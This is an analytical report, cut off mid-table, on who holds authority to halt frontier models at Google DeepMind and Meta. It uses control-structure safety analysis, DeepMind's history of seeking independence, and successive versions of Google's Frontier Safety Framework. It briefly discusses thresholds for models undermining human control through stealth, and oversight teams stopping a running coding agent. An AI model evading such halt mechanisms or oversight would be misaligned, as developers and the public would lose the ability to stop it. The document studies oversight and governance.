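# Reconstructing who can halt an AI model at Google DeepMind and Meta

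## What a control chain is, and what a parent company adds to it

Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs both build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest capability available. Google DeepMind is a unit of Google, which belongs to the holding company Alphabet. Meta Superintelligence Labs is a division of Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Both are embedded labs, meaning they sit inside a company with other large businesses, in these cases mostly advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic are standalone developers, because building models is their main business. All four have published safety frameworks, which set rules for testing models for severe risks and acting on the results. In a bad enough case, that could mean delaying or stopping a model. It is harder to establish who would stop it. A parent company may make this harder still,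 though there are reasons to doubt that, and the claim needs testing.

Halt authority is the power to stop or hold a model. The control chain is the sequence of people and bodies through which a decision about halting a model passes, together with the information that flows back to them. Suppose a model is ready and has a launch date, but a safety reviewer reads the test results, decides that the safeguards against misuse are too weak, and sends her manager a written objection. What happens next depends on things that an organisation chart rarely shows: whether the launch needs her signature or only her opinion, whether her manager can move the date, and whether an executive on the product side can move it back.

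### Controllers, control actions and feedback

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a safety engineering theory of why accidents happen, called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). STAMP treats safety as a control problem. An accident can happen even when every part works as designed, if nothing keeps the whole system within safe limits. Older theories explain accidents by finding the part that broke. The handbook's examples include the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose leg sensors produced false signals as the legs unfolded. The software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. Those signals were normal for the sensors, but the software's requirements did not account for them.

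STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the theory's working method. The analyst names the losses to prevent, draws the system as a set of control loops, looks for commands that could lead to a loss, and then asks why someone might give such a command or fail to give a safe one. In *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which applies STPA to AI, a controller can be an algorithm, a person or an organisation. It issues control actions, which constrain whatever lies below it, and receives feedback from that level. It also has a process model, its picture of the situation, which can be wrong if the feedback is wrong or late. The method can be applied to companies. Leveson (2003) had already used it on the organisational and social side of a public water system as well as the physical side.

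This diagram roughly shows the reviewer's case for an invented lab that has a parent company. The most senior controller is at the top.

| Controller | Control actions going down | Feedback coming up |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive of the parent | Budget, priorities, choice of the lab's head | The head's summaries; sales and launch forecasts from other divisions |
| Head of the lab | Launch date; an order to hold or proceed | The release approver's decision, with or without the objection attached |
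| Release approver | Approval or refusal | Test results; the reviewer's objection |
| Model team | Training, safeguards, switching the model on or off | Test scores, logs, incident reports |

The reviewer has no row, and in the drawing she has an arrow going up but none coming down, unless a rule gives her one. Leveson and Thomas point out that simply drawing the structure can expose such flaws, where information reaches people who can't act on it. They list other flaws that apply here just as well. A controller may lack the feedback needed to choose safely, as would a parent company's chief executive who received only the launch forecasts. Two controllers may also give the same team conflicting orders, with no way to resolve them.

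A company could also give halt authority to the right people and get no benefit from it if warnings or decisions come too late. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies the method to a company that uses an AI coding agent on its own software and has a safety and security oversight team that can kill a running copy of the agent. In one scenario, the team correctly sees that it should act, but the company's decision procedure takes so long that the order no longer helps. In another, there is a warning signal, but it sits in a queue or gets lost. Neither scenario is based on an actual incident.

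### Different ways of saying no

Leveson and Thomas write that a control structure "does not assume obedience". An arrow in the diagram shows that a command can be sent, but the recipient may not follow it. Power within a company can likewise differ from what the rules say. Formal authority is the power that a written rule or charter gives to a role or body. Effective authority is the power someone is shown to have by what happened when a decision was made or contested. A committee can hold a veto for years and be too afraid to use it, while a founder with no role in the procedure can get a launch moved with a phone call.

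Advising, approving, vetoing and overruling are different powers that are easily confused. An adviser gives an opinion that the decision-maker may ignore. An approver has to say yes before the model can go ahead, whereas a model subject to a veto goes ahead unless the veto holder objects. Overruling means replacing another person's decision with one's own, so a veto that someone else can overrule is in effect only advice. Company documents often say that a group "reviews" models, which could mean that it advises, approves or holds a veto.

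The effect of a refusal also depends on what is refused. Holding a release keeps a model from the public, but the model still exists, and staff may already be using it. After launch, a company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but it cannot recall one whose weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, people have already downloaded. The release format therefore partly determines how much power the company has to halt the model after launch. Meta kept the option of withdrawing Muse Spark when it decided against an open-source release of the model, whose launch Wang oversaw, according to Financial Express' *From Meta’s $14.3 billion bet to clash with Mark Zuckerberg*.

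Internal use of a model starts before its release, and a release committee may never review it. Stopping a coding agent that has access to the company's systems is useful only if it happens within minutes. Training starts earlier still, and whoever allocates the computers may have the practical power to stop it. A person could have the power to stop one of the three (training, internal use or release) and have no say over the other two.

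### Six questions for every case

An outsider trying to reconstruct a decision can put the same six questions to any company:

1. Who assesses the risk?
2. Who approves release?
3. Who can hold a release?
4. Who can stop training or internal use?
5. Who can overrule them?
6. Is there a dated record of the power being used?

The second and third questions can have different answers, since a product executive with no role in approval may still be able to hold a launch. The fifth has to be repeated until the answer is someone nobody can overrule, usually the company's board or the shareholders who elect it.

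The sixth question is the hardest to answer, because a late model is weak evidence that anyone has the authority to halt it. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported in August that Gemini 3.5 Pro, then the next flagship in Google's main family of models, was months behind its June launch target. The delay could be due to disappointing test scores, a shortage of computing power, or a safety objection that someone upheld. Nolan does not say who, if anyone, held the model back. To answer the question, a record would need to identify the person or body that halted a model, the date, and the reason.

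### Grading the evidence

Each claim about who can halt a model is stated, reported or inferred. A stated claim comes from the company itself, in a framework, a filing, a blog post or an executive's signed memo. A reported claim comes from journalists, former staff, or documents that the company did not publish and has not confirmed. An inferred claim appears in no source but follows, with varying certainty, from information in the sources.

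Koray Kavukcuoglu, who has run Google DeepMind since August 2026, can probably hold the release of a Gemini model, but this claim is graded as inferred because neither of the two sources here says so. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, announced the appointment in a memo, quoted by 9to5Google (2026), which says that Kavukcuoglu will "oversee Gemini model development, Frontier AI research, and the Gemini app and developer teams". His oversight of these areas is therefore graded as stated. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) adds that he had been more formally involved in recent model releases than his predecessor, which is graded as reported, though it rests on one unnamed source. Someone who oversees both the model and the app could presumably delay a launch, and the inference rests on that. The grade would rise if Google published a rule that named his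 role, or if a newspaper gave a dated account of him using the power.

The grades record where a claim comes from and are a poor guide to its credibility. A company's own text is the best evidence of its formal rules. But it may be weaker evidence of effective authority than a well-documented news report, since a company has every reason to say its controls work.

### The two companies in late 2026

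Google DeepMind was formed in 2023, when Pichai merged DeepMind, the London lab Google had bought in 2014, with Google Brain, a research unit in the United States. NDTV's *Google Names Nobel Laurate Demis Hassabis To New AI Role* covers this history and the leadership change of 5 August 2026. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, stepped down as chief executive and became chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, with few people reporting to him. Kavukcuoglu, previously chief technology officer, took over daily operations as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, and kept his second title as Alphabet's chief AI architect. He was still in charge on 30 November, when the Financial Times published an interview with him that Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) summarises.

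The management line runs from Kavukcuoglu to Pichai and from Pichai to Alphabet's board. Other bodies operate alongside it, including the Launch Review forum, which approves model releases according to Google's February 2026 account, and several councils with advisory or review roles. Google co-founder Sergey Brin has no place in the reporting line that Google announced in August, but Mint describes him as working with AI researchers at the company's headquarters, and Kavukcuoglu credits him with adding focus to the work. If his view influences release decisions, he has effective authority that a chart of the reporting line would not show.

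The chain looks shorter at Meta. Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, joined in June 2025 as Meta's first chief AI officer and leads Meta Superintelligence Labs. The New Indian Express' *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* still listed him in both roles in late November 2026. Above him is Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive. Under Meta's framework, a Director of Alignment and Risk assesses frontier models under the Chief AI Officer's supervision, and the Chief AI Officer approves their deployment, so the person who leads the building of the models also approves their release.

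The core group that makes the models in Wang's lab has fewer than 200 people and probably closer to 100, according to Exame's *Como um jovem de 28 anos conquistou Zuckerberg* (2026), which relays an account in Fortune. The group relies on Meta's far larger engineering, infrastructure and product staff. Infrastructure is a separate organisation, and Dave Brown is succeeding Santosh Janardhan as its head, according to News India Times' *Meta’s Long-Time Head Of Infrastructure, Engineering Santosh Janardhan To Depart In 2027* (2026). Another group, Meta Compute, plans how the company obtains and allocates computing capacity. Janardhan has led it with Dina Powell McCormick, Meta's president, and Daniel Gross, a vice president of product. One could infer that some of these people are able to cut off a training run's computing capacity, but no source says that any of them has a formal role in stopping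 a run for safety reasons.

### Three ways a parent could obscure the chain

The simplest hypothesis is that a parent company adds layers of control. A standalone developer's chain ends with its own chief executive and board, whereas a lab inside a larger company also has the parent's executives above it, and each of them is another person who can overrule a decision. At Google, for example, Kavukcuoglu answered to Pichai as chief AI architect and to Hassabis as chief technology officer from June 2025, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025). If Pichai and Hassabis had disagreed about a model, an outsider could not have told from the titles whose decision was final.

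But the change of August 2026 left him with one superior, which makes the chain easier to follow. Axios reports that some Google DeepMind staff saw the same change as a further loss of influence for the unit, whose head no longer has the title of chief executive. Both readings can be right, since a lab may lose independence while its chain of control becomes easier to trace. At Meta, the extra authority seems to lie beside the chain more than above it. Financial Express, relaying The New York Times and Business Insider, describes engineering teams moving from Wang's oversight to a new applied engineering division under Maher Saba, an executive from Meta's hardware business.

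Product goals could also blur the chain by making safety decisions hard to tell from commercial ones. Kavukcuoglu now oversees both Gemini's development and the Gemini app. Cyprus Mail's *Google AI shake-up puts Greek Cypriot Hassabis in top science role* (2026) reports that, according to an unnamed source who spoke to Reuters, senior executives at Google Cloud, which sells AI services to businesses, welcomed his appointment. Meta's chief financial officer warned that failure of the company's bet on Wang's lab would be "very, very bad in financial terms", a remark quoted in Witman's *A 44-minute call and a memo* (2026) from a podcast with Zuckerberg and Wang. Under such pressure, executives might push a launch through despite an objection, or delay one over quality and later call the delay caution.

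It is much less clear that only embedded labs face this pressure. Standalone developers also sell products, and they have no search or advertising profits to live on if a model is late. Axios counts Google's highly profitable products among its strengths because they help pay for the AI race. A rich parent might therefore make it easier to hold a model back. For the hypothesis to hold, the cases would have to show product executives deciding matters that the written rules assign to someone else.

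The last hypothesis is that an embedded lab may be easy to trace at the top of the control chain, where securities law forces disclosure, but obscure in the middle, where someone reads the reviewer's objection and decides what to do with it. A listed parent must publish accounts, board rules and the names of its large shareholders, including the founders whose votes control Alphabet and Meta. A private developer can keep most of that to itself. But a parent writes for investors and regulators who want to know about the whole company, and a decision about one model may be too small to appear. Mint puts Alphabet's 2026 outlay on AI infrastructure and other initiatives at about $205 billion, and Exame gives Meta's planned capital spending as $130 billion to $145 billion. Neither total shows what the lab receives, let alone who could halt a training run. Pichai's description of Kavukcuoglu's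 job lists the teams he oversees but leaves out what he may refuse.

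## DeepMind's attempts to gain independence from Google, 2014 to 2021

For about seven years, DeepMind's founders tried to get a binding limit on what Google could do with their work. They began with a condition of the 2014 sale and later asked for a separate company. The effort ended in April 2021, when Hassabis told staff that a board made up mostly of Google executives would review the lab's research. Most of the details come from unnamed sources in news reports, though one founder has since spoken on the record about some of it.

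### The ethics board in the 2014 sale

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do any intellectual task about as well as a person. The lab had no product to sell when Google made its offer in January 2014. The founders feared losing their independence, according to people familiar with the decision, but Google's money would keep the lab alive and give them time for research. Google has never disclosed the price, which three people put at around $650 million. Hassabis said in a documentary a decade later that the sale had let the team operate independently in London and keep away from products.

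The deal included an ethics board. Seven years later, it was still unclear what the board covered or who sat on it, according to techyes' *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*.

In 2019, The Economist's magazine *1843* described a contract between DeepMind and Google called the Ethics and Safety ReviewAgreement. According to 9to5Google's summary of the article, the contract said that the Ethics Board would control any AGI that DeepMind created. *1843* relied on a single unnamed source, which is weak evidence for such an important claim.

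If the account is right, the board had an unusual kind of halt authority, which would have begun only once AGI existed. The board would have had no say over ordinary systems, such as the software DeepMind built to run Google's data centres more efficiently or to make Android batteries last longer. Google, which owned and funded the lab, could use those as it liked. Somebody would also have had to decide when AGI existed, and a parent company that wanted to keep a system could insist that it was not AGI.

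Futurism, summarising the same article, writes that the safeguards could leave the technology with Hassabis and his team, while 9to5Google writes that it goes to the board. These are equivalent only if the founders controlled the board, which an outsider can't tell without a list of members. Futurism adds that some of *1843*'s anonymous sources doubted that DeepMind would ever work out how to build AGI, in which case the clause would never have taken effect. That assumption looks less safe now that Hassabis has told staff he feels AGI is "close at hand", in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (August 2026), a pair of messages from him and Pichai.

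The contract may also have been hard to enforce. Under English company law, whoever holds a majority of a company's votes can remove its directors, and whoever holds three quarters can rewrite its articles, the rules that govern how it operates. Google controlled the votes after the sale, so it could have appointed DeepMind directors who were willing to cancel the agreement, unless the founders or other outsiders had signed it in their own names. This is an inference from general law, not from the contract, but it would explain why the founders later asked for a different corporate structure when they supposedly already had a promise.

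### Proposals for a separate company

In 2015 Google reorganised itself under a parent company, Alphabet. This allowed some of its businesses to become separate Alphabet companies, as the self-driving car project, now called Waymo, soon did. Hassabis wanted the same for DeepMind, according to three people familiar with the effort. Alphabet executives opposed it, among them Ruth Porat, now the company's president and chief investment officer. They argued that AI was too strategic to separate from Google, and that DeepMind, unlike Waymo, had only one customer, Google. These are business reasons, so the executives may have opposed the move without objecting to the founders' safety concerns.

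After this refusal, DeepMind still had some distance from Google's product divisions because, according to techyes, it was a separate company inside Alphabet until 2023. But Alphabet, as the parent company, could take that distance away, and the founders wanted more independence.

DeepMind's public filings in Britain support the executives' point about customers. The operating company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, is owned by DeepMind Holdings Limited and ultimately by Alphabet. In the five years to 2024, DeepMind reported more than $7.8 billion in revenue, all of it internal payments for technology used elsewhere in the group, and spent more than $9.6 billion of Google's capital on operating expenses. Most of those years fall after the talks had ended, but in 2021 techyes was already describing large losses and Google's strong wish to make some money from the research. An independent DeepMind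 would have needed continued funding from Google or new funding from someone else.

These filings are good evidence of ownership and financial dependence. They are much less useful for finding out who holds a veto, since a company does not usually have to put its private contracts on the public register. The directors' names do not show who holds a veto either, because the owner could replace the British company's directors even if all of them were DeepMind founders.

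Hassabis kept trying, and at a staff retreat in Scotland in 2017, he and other DeepMind leaders said they planned to break away from Google, according to three people familiar with the event. Parmy Olson described the plans in The Wall Street Journal in May 2021. One option was a partial spinout, according to Singh (2021) in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* Alphabet would presumably have kept some of the shares and let the founders or outside investors hold the rest. DeepMind's power would have depended on the split. With a small minority of the votes, the founders could have objected at shareholder meetings but blocked very little, unless the terms gave their shares special rights.

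Another option was a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use. The founders reasoned that no single corporation should control an AI as powerful as the one they were researching, according to unnamed people familiar with the plans. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) quotes this part of the Journal's report. British nonprofit groups are often companies limited by guarantee, which have members instead of shareholders. If DeepMind had become one, Google could not have owned shares in it, though it could have kept contracts to fund the lab and use its research. The members usually elect the directors, so whoever chose the members would have had the final say, and the structure would have changed little if Google chose most of them.

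### The outside board of 2019

Suleyman also worked on a milder measure, a group of outsiders to look at Google's more sensitive technologies. He told Rob Wiblin in a 2023 podcast interview that he had spent a huge amount of his ten years at DeepMind trying to build external oversight into how it made its systems, which he called "a pretty painful exercise". Google announced a board with nine independent members in 2019, after two years of preparation.

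Suleyman said the nine had no legal power to block a technology and could not investigate beyond their scope. They also depended on what the company chose to show them. In control-structure terms, the board would have had no control action, and the people it was overseeing would have selected its feedback. Suleyman still thought it a significant step, because nobody outside the company had previously had that much access.

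The board ended within a week, for reasons that had little to do with halt authority. One member was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, and critics campaigned against her over past remarks that Suleyman describes as transphobic and homophobic. Three members stepped down under pressure, and eventually she did too. The board's failure is weak evidence that Google would not tolerate oversight, because Google had agreed to the board and it ended over a public controversy. However, Google may have agreed because the board could not stop anything.

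Suleyman said of the wider effort, "Naturally, power doesn't want that", although he thought Google fairly well-intentioned and compared it to a traditional bureaucracy. He is a better witness than an unnamed source because he took part and spoke on the record. But by the time he gave this account, he had left Google, was running his own AI company, and had a book to promote.

### The end of the talks

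In April 2021, Hassabis told DeepMind's staff on a video call that the effort to negotiate more autonomy was over. He said an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the lab's AI research and its applications. The Journal reported both statements, citing people familiar with the matter. According to Singh, Alphabet called off the negotiations.

This was close to a reversal of the 2014 agreement as *1843* described it. The earlier board was supposed to keep AGI from becoming just another Google technology, whereas Google's executives could outvote everyone else on the new one. It therefore hardly mattered to DeepMind whether the new board held a veto or only gave advice, since Google could use it to stop DeepMind but not the other way around. It is unclear whether this board replaced the one from 2014, or whether the original agreement, if it existed, lapsed. Legg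 now leads the AGI Safety Council, an internal body with a similar-sounding purpose, which Google DeepMind (2025) describes in its account of preparing for AGI.

The two sides explain what happened differently. Several people familiar with Hassabis's efforts say he believed that only a lab detached from Google's profit motive could make sure AI was developed responsibly. Some who know him say, less flatteringly, that he thought he was the scientist best placed to develop AI safely and wanted to do it alone. Google has said very little. A spokesperson stated in 2025 that DeepMind had looked for the structure that best suited its goals and that this changes over time, which makes the dispute sound routine. The reasons that Alphabet's executives reportedly gave in 2015 are more informative, and AI did not become less strategic for Google in the next six years.

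Sebastian Mallaby's biography, *The Infinity Machine*, may be the fullest account of Hassabis's own thinking. Mallaby spoke with him for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*, and also interviewed other people. Those conversations are valuable for learning why Hassabis wanted independence, but less reliable for establishing what Alphabet was ever prepared to sign, because Hassabis was a party to the negotiation.

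### The merger with Google Brain

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. It used the Transformer, a model design that Google Brain researchers had published five years earlier, and Google suddenly looked slow. Google then merged DeepMind with Google Brain on 20 April 2023. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) reported that the aim was to "significantly accelerate" progress in AI.

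The merger also moved DeepMind into Google itself, according to techyes. The two teams were not an obvious match, since DeepMind was famous for applying AI to games and to predicting protein shapes, and Brain had different priorities. Hassabis took charge of the combined unit and became responsible for Google's AI as a whole.

The merger with Google Brain ended much of DeepMind's remaining separateness, and a legal agreement might not have survived it. The British company still exists, but the lab now includes former Brain staff, who had worked for Google all along, so a veto held by the company alone would be of limited use. If the 2014 contract is still in force and a future version of Gemini counts as AGI, lawyers would have to argue over whether a model built by both groups was DeepMind's creation. The contract might not settle this, since the parties wrote it nine years before the merger.

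Before the merger, Google's products could mostly carry on if DeepMind declined to help. Now they run on its models. Hassabis called the lab "the AI engine room of Google" in his 2026 message, which mentions the Gemini app and the AI features in Google Search. A refusal from DeepMind would now carry more weight, though Google would also have more reason to overrule it. A spinout has become much harder to imagine, because Google would lose the lab that builds the models its products depend on.

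Hassabis, the founder who pushed hardest for a legal check on Google, has since handed over the running of the lab. Pichai's message describes Hassabis, now chair, as "advising across models and research" and does not mention any power to approve or refuse a model.

### Does the failed bid prove that the lab has no veto?

DeepMind's founders asked for legal protection for a power that would hold even when Google disagreed. Alphabet refused, and the talks ended in 2021 without giving DeepMind a legally protected veto. The reported 2014 agreement may be an exception, if it still exists and a court would uphold it.

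A company can let its lab refuse things without any such protection. Pichai could promise Kavukcuoglu that no model will launch over his objection, and keep that promise for years, without changing any legal document. The promise would give the head of the lab effective authority while it lasted, though Pichai could withdraw it at any time. The history of the negotiations can't rule out such an arrangement.

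Some episodes suggest that DeepMind had considerable freedom in practice. In 2016 Hassabis offered a $1 million prize for a match between AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, and the champion Lee Sedol. He did so without Google's approval, according to one person familiar with the finances, and Google paid anyway. Around 2019, OpenAI's leaders proposed that if either lab came close to AGI, it should tell the other and the two should work together. Hassabis declined, according to four people familiar with the episode. DeepMind also spent years on a project to apply AI to financial trading, with more than 20 researchers and engineers. The project faded away, partly because markets proved difficult for the AI and partly because Hassabis was more interested in other things.

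None of these was a safety halt, and all came before the merger. They do show the head of the lab making decisions with money or strategy at stake, apparently without Alphabet reversing him. The offer from OpenAI makes it harder to equate the lab's independence with caution, because the people who described the offer said its purpose was to keep either lab from cutting corners on safety.

Alphabet's known refusals in 2015 and 2021 were about who should own and govern DeepMind, not whether to release or stop a particular system. They therefore can't be used to estimate how often Alphabet overrules DeepMind about a model. That estimate would require a list of the occasions when DeepMind wanted to hold a model back and what happened each time.

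Even a complete list of the times Google overruled the lab could mislead. The list would be empty if the lab's managers never objected because they expected to lose, but also if the lab held back whatever it liked and Google never interfered. To tell these two cases apart, an outsider would need to know about objections that people considered and then dropped, and companies rarely have a reason to record those.

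Senior researchers can also put pressure on Google by leaving. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026 with several colleagues to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that he told The New York Times they might make decisions that are not purely in the company's financial interests. Google is investing in the new company. Dean did not describe his departure as a protest over safety, but the prospect of losing people like him gives Google some reason to hesitate before overruling its lab. Resigning over a model is still a poor substitute for a veto, because Google keeps the model.

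## Who approves a Gemini model

DeepMind never won a legal veto over Google, so any power its staff have to stop a Gemini model comes from Google's internal rules. Google publishes some of these in its Frontier Safety Framework, which has gone through four versions since 2024. The framework is built around Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), the levels at which a model without extra safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. For example, a model would reach one if it gave attackers enough help with high-impact cyberattacks.

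The framework is fairly detailed about the tests and arguments required before a release. Its latest version leaves the release decision to "the appropriate governance function", which could be a committee, a department or one person. This may not be the Launch Review forum, which approves model releases according to Google's February 2026 account.

### Four versions in two years

| Version | Who approves the response plan after a warning | Who clears a release | Wording on a hold |
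|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | Nobody named | Nobody named | Google "would put on hold" deployment or development, or add other protocols |
| 2.0, February 2025 | Three councils, given as examples | "The appropriate corporate governance body" | The plan "may involve" a hold |
| 3.0, September 2025 | No approval step | "The appropriate governance function" | None |
| 3.1, April 2026 | No approval step | "The appropriate governance function" | None |

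In version 1.0, Google DeepMind (2024) planned for the possibility that a model might trigger the warning tests before the right safeguards were ready. It would then put the model on hold or add protocols, such as more precise tests. The second option allowed training to continue, so even the firmest of the four texts did not commit the company to stopping.

Google DeepMind (2025) softened the wording in version 2.0. If the available safeguards might not be enough, the response plan "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold". A response plan is the company's decision about what to do with a model that has set off a warning. This version's examples of who would approve the plan were the lab's own AGI Safety Council and Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. The list used "and/or" and was introduced with "such as", so one council might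 have been enough, or Google could have used a different body.

Still, a council that must approve the plan can refuse any plan that lacks a hold, which is close to having the power to impose one. Version 2.0 of Google's framework therefore comes closer than any other version so far to publicly identifying who could stop a model's training.

In version 2.0, Google gave examples of councils that might approve the plan for handling a model that had reached a CCL, but no examples of who would approve its release, which was a separate decision. The model could go on general release only after a body that Google did not name found its safety case adequate. A safety case is a reviewable argument that a model's severe risks have been reduced to an acceptable level.

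Seven months later, Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which no longer included the councils, the governance section or the sentence about a hold. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, introduced it as the company's most comprehensive approach yet. They explained several additions, including a new CCL for harmful manipulation, but did not mention the deletions.

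Version 3.0 broadened the rule on release, although the people applying it became harder to identify. Version 2.0 had required an approved safety case only for general availability, whereas version 3.0 required one for any external deployment. It also extended the requirement to large-scale internal use of models that had reached a CCL for machine learning research and development (ML R&D), meaning that they could greatly speed up AI research. The deletion matters most for training, because nothing comparable replaced the deleted sentence there.

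Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, brought back a three-sentence governance section but not the sentence about a hold. It also tightened the wording that introduces the conditions for accepting a model's risk, from "if, for example" in version 3.0 to "if". Google DeepMind still listed version 3.1 as the latest in July 2026. Version 3.1 probably also governed Gemini 4 Argon, the frontier model Google announced that September, since Google's safety report on Argon uses a type of threshold that version 3.1 introduced.

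### From a warning test to an accepted risk

Suppose Google has trained a new model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Version 3.1 sets out five steps for such a case.

The first is risk identification, in which Google looks for ways its models could cause serious harm. It has settled on four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and ML R&D together with misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions. The invented model falls under cyberattacks.

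The next step is the inherent risk assessment, which estimates how dangerous the model would be without safeguards. Google commits to a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external release. It consists mostly of early warning evaluations, which test for specific dangerous abilities. Testers give the model tools and extra computing power to see what someone making an effort could do with it. Each CCL has an alert threshold set slightly below it. If the model crosses that threshold, a model may reach the CCL before the next full assessment.

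A later version of the same model gets a lighter check first. It needs a full assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities and Google also believes that these could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. The governance function can also allow low-risk external releases, such as one to a few trusted testers, without a full assessment if it finds the remaining risk acceptable. Whoever makes these decisions has some power over whether a full assessment happens, but only the exception for low-risk releases mentions a governance function.

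In the third step, risk mitigation, Google looks more closely at a model that has crossed an alert threshold and prepares a response plan. For the cyber model, the plan would mostly consist of safeguards. Security mitigations protect the weights from theft, and deployment mitigations make the released model harder to misuse, for instance by training it to refuse dangerous requests and by monitoring accounts. As part of the plan, Google may also update the alert threshold if it decides that the risk is acceptable and that the model is still far from the CCL. That could be sensible when a test has proved too sensitive, but a safety reviewer might want to contest the decision, and the framework has had no approval step for response plans since version 3.0.

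The residual risk assessment comes fourth and covers the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. A model that has reached a CCL also needs a safety case. Google can consider how well the safeguards withstand attack, how many people will get access, and how often people have tried to misuse similar models. For misuse risks, Google may also conclude that its release adds little risk if another company's public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards.

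The last step is the risk acceptance determination. For the cyber model, the governance function must find the residual risk acceptable before any external release. If it doesn't, the model stays inside Google at least until the team improves the safeguards or the argument. A model that has reached no threshold passes automatically under the framework.

Google DeepMind acknowledges that these assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and describes the aim as "balancing safety with innovation". Because the decision rests on judgement, and partly on what competitors have released, a safety researcher and the head of a product division could read the same safety case and honestly disagree. Who serves as the governance function therefore matters more than it would if a model failed whenever it scored above a fixed number.

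### What the process can stop

Version 3.1 also introduced two Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which are lower thresholds for harm that would be significant but not severe. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and the other covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches the second threshold when Google can't rule out that, without extra safeguards, the model would significantly undermine human control. Google's obligations after a model reaches a TCL or a CCL depend on the kind of risk and on what the company wants to do with the model.

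| What Google wants to do | Model at a misuse threshold | Model at an ML R&D or misalignment threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Release it outside Google | Approval of the residual risk; adequate security | Approval of the residual risk; adequate security |
| Use it internally for high-risk work | Adequate security | Approval of the residual risk; adequate security |
| Use it internally for other work | Adequate security | Adequate security |
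| Develop it further | Adequate security | Adequate security |

The bottom row is the only remaining basis in the framework for stopping training. Google explicitly exempts further development from the requirement for adequate deployment safeguards, but not from the security requirement. On a strict reading, a model whose weights Google could not protect well enough would fail the test for further development.

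That would be a narrow reason to stop, and Google could avoid it fairly easily. It could meet the recommended security level, decide that its existing security is adequate (for example, because it matches other companies' security for similar models), or decide that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. The framework assigns the security decision to "we" rather than to the governance function. The concern is theft or tampering, so a researcher who thought that the training itself was making a model dangerous would have no step at which to object.

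Internal use is covered better than training. Google defines high-risk internal deployment as staff use that could enable severe threat scenarios. Its examples are building security infrastructure and automating ML R&D. Version 3.0 used the scale of the deployment as the test. The new wording could cover a small team doing something dangerous, though it might also miss a very large deployment that seemed harmless.

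Argon shows how hard it could be to tell which uses are high-risk. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model* (2026) reports that Google's engineers had been using the model for debugging and large-scale changes to the company's code. In an early demonstration, a group of Argon agents freed more than 300 tebibytes of memory across Google's data centres by finding and applying savings. Automating changes to the machines that run a company's AI seems at least close to Google's examples of high-risk use. Someone at Google would have had to decide whether it counted, and version 3.1 does not identify that person.

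Approval for high-risk internal use may also come too late. It applies to models that have reached an ML R&D or misalignment threshold, but the only fixed deadline for checking whether a model has reached one is its first external release. Engineers may have been using the model for weeks by then. Google writes that it runs the process throughout development, "as appropriate", and that it will periodically reassess the misalignment risk of models already at the stealth threshold. Google could therefore check a model before engineers start using it, but these rules don't require it to.

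Google does not require approval for internal use of a model where misuse risks are concerned. It reasons that background checks, access restrictions and similar controls already address the risk of an employee misusing a model. That is plausible for most staff, but the controls would also have to work against the rare employee who passes the background check, has legitimate access and intends to misuse the model.

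The framework is also vague about what happens after a release. If Google finds a problem through monitoring, it may update its safeguards, and it must send material changes in a safety case to the governance function for review. The framework has no step for withdrawing the model, although Google could switch off a model that runs on its own servers.

### The forum and the four councils

Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes separate launch processes for models and products. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases", while applications built on the models go through centralised expert risk reviews and their own launch forums. A new Gemini model would therefore need the lab's approval, and a Search feature that used it would need a second approval elsewhere in Google. Someone on the product side could block the feature without blocking the model. Blocking the model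 could have a wider effect, because it would also block the feature unless Google lets products use models that the forum has not yet approved.

The same passage describes the AGI Futures Council, which consists of members of Google's senior management and Alphabet's board. Its role is to advise the board and management on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI, including technical safety priorities. These topics are too broad for the council to be an obvious place to decide whether a particular Gemini model launches. Its members may still have a great deal of power in their other jobs, and a director who hears something alarming at the council could raise it with the full board.

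Google has disclosed different amounts about the five bodies.

| Body | Where it sits | Published role | Known members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch Review forum | Google DeepMind | Reviews and approves model releases | None named |
| AGI Safety Council | Google DeepMind | Analyses risks from AGI and recommends safety measures; an example of a body that approved response plans under version 2.0 | Shane Legg leads it |
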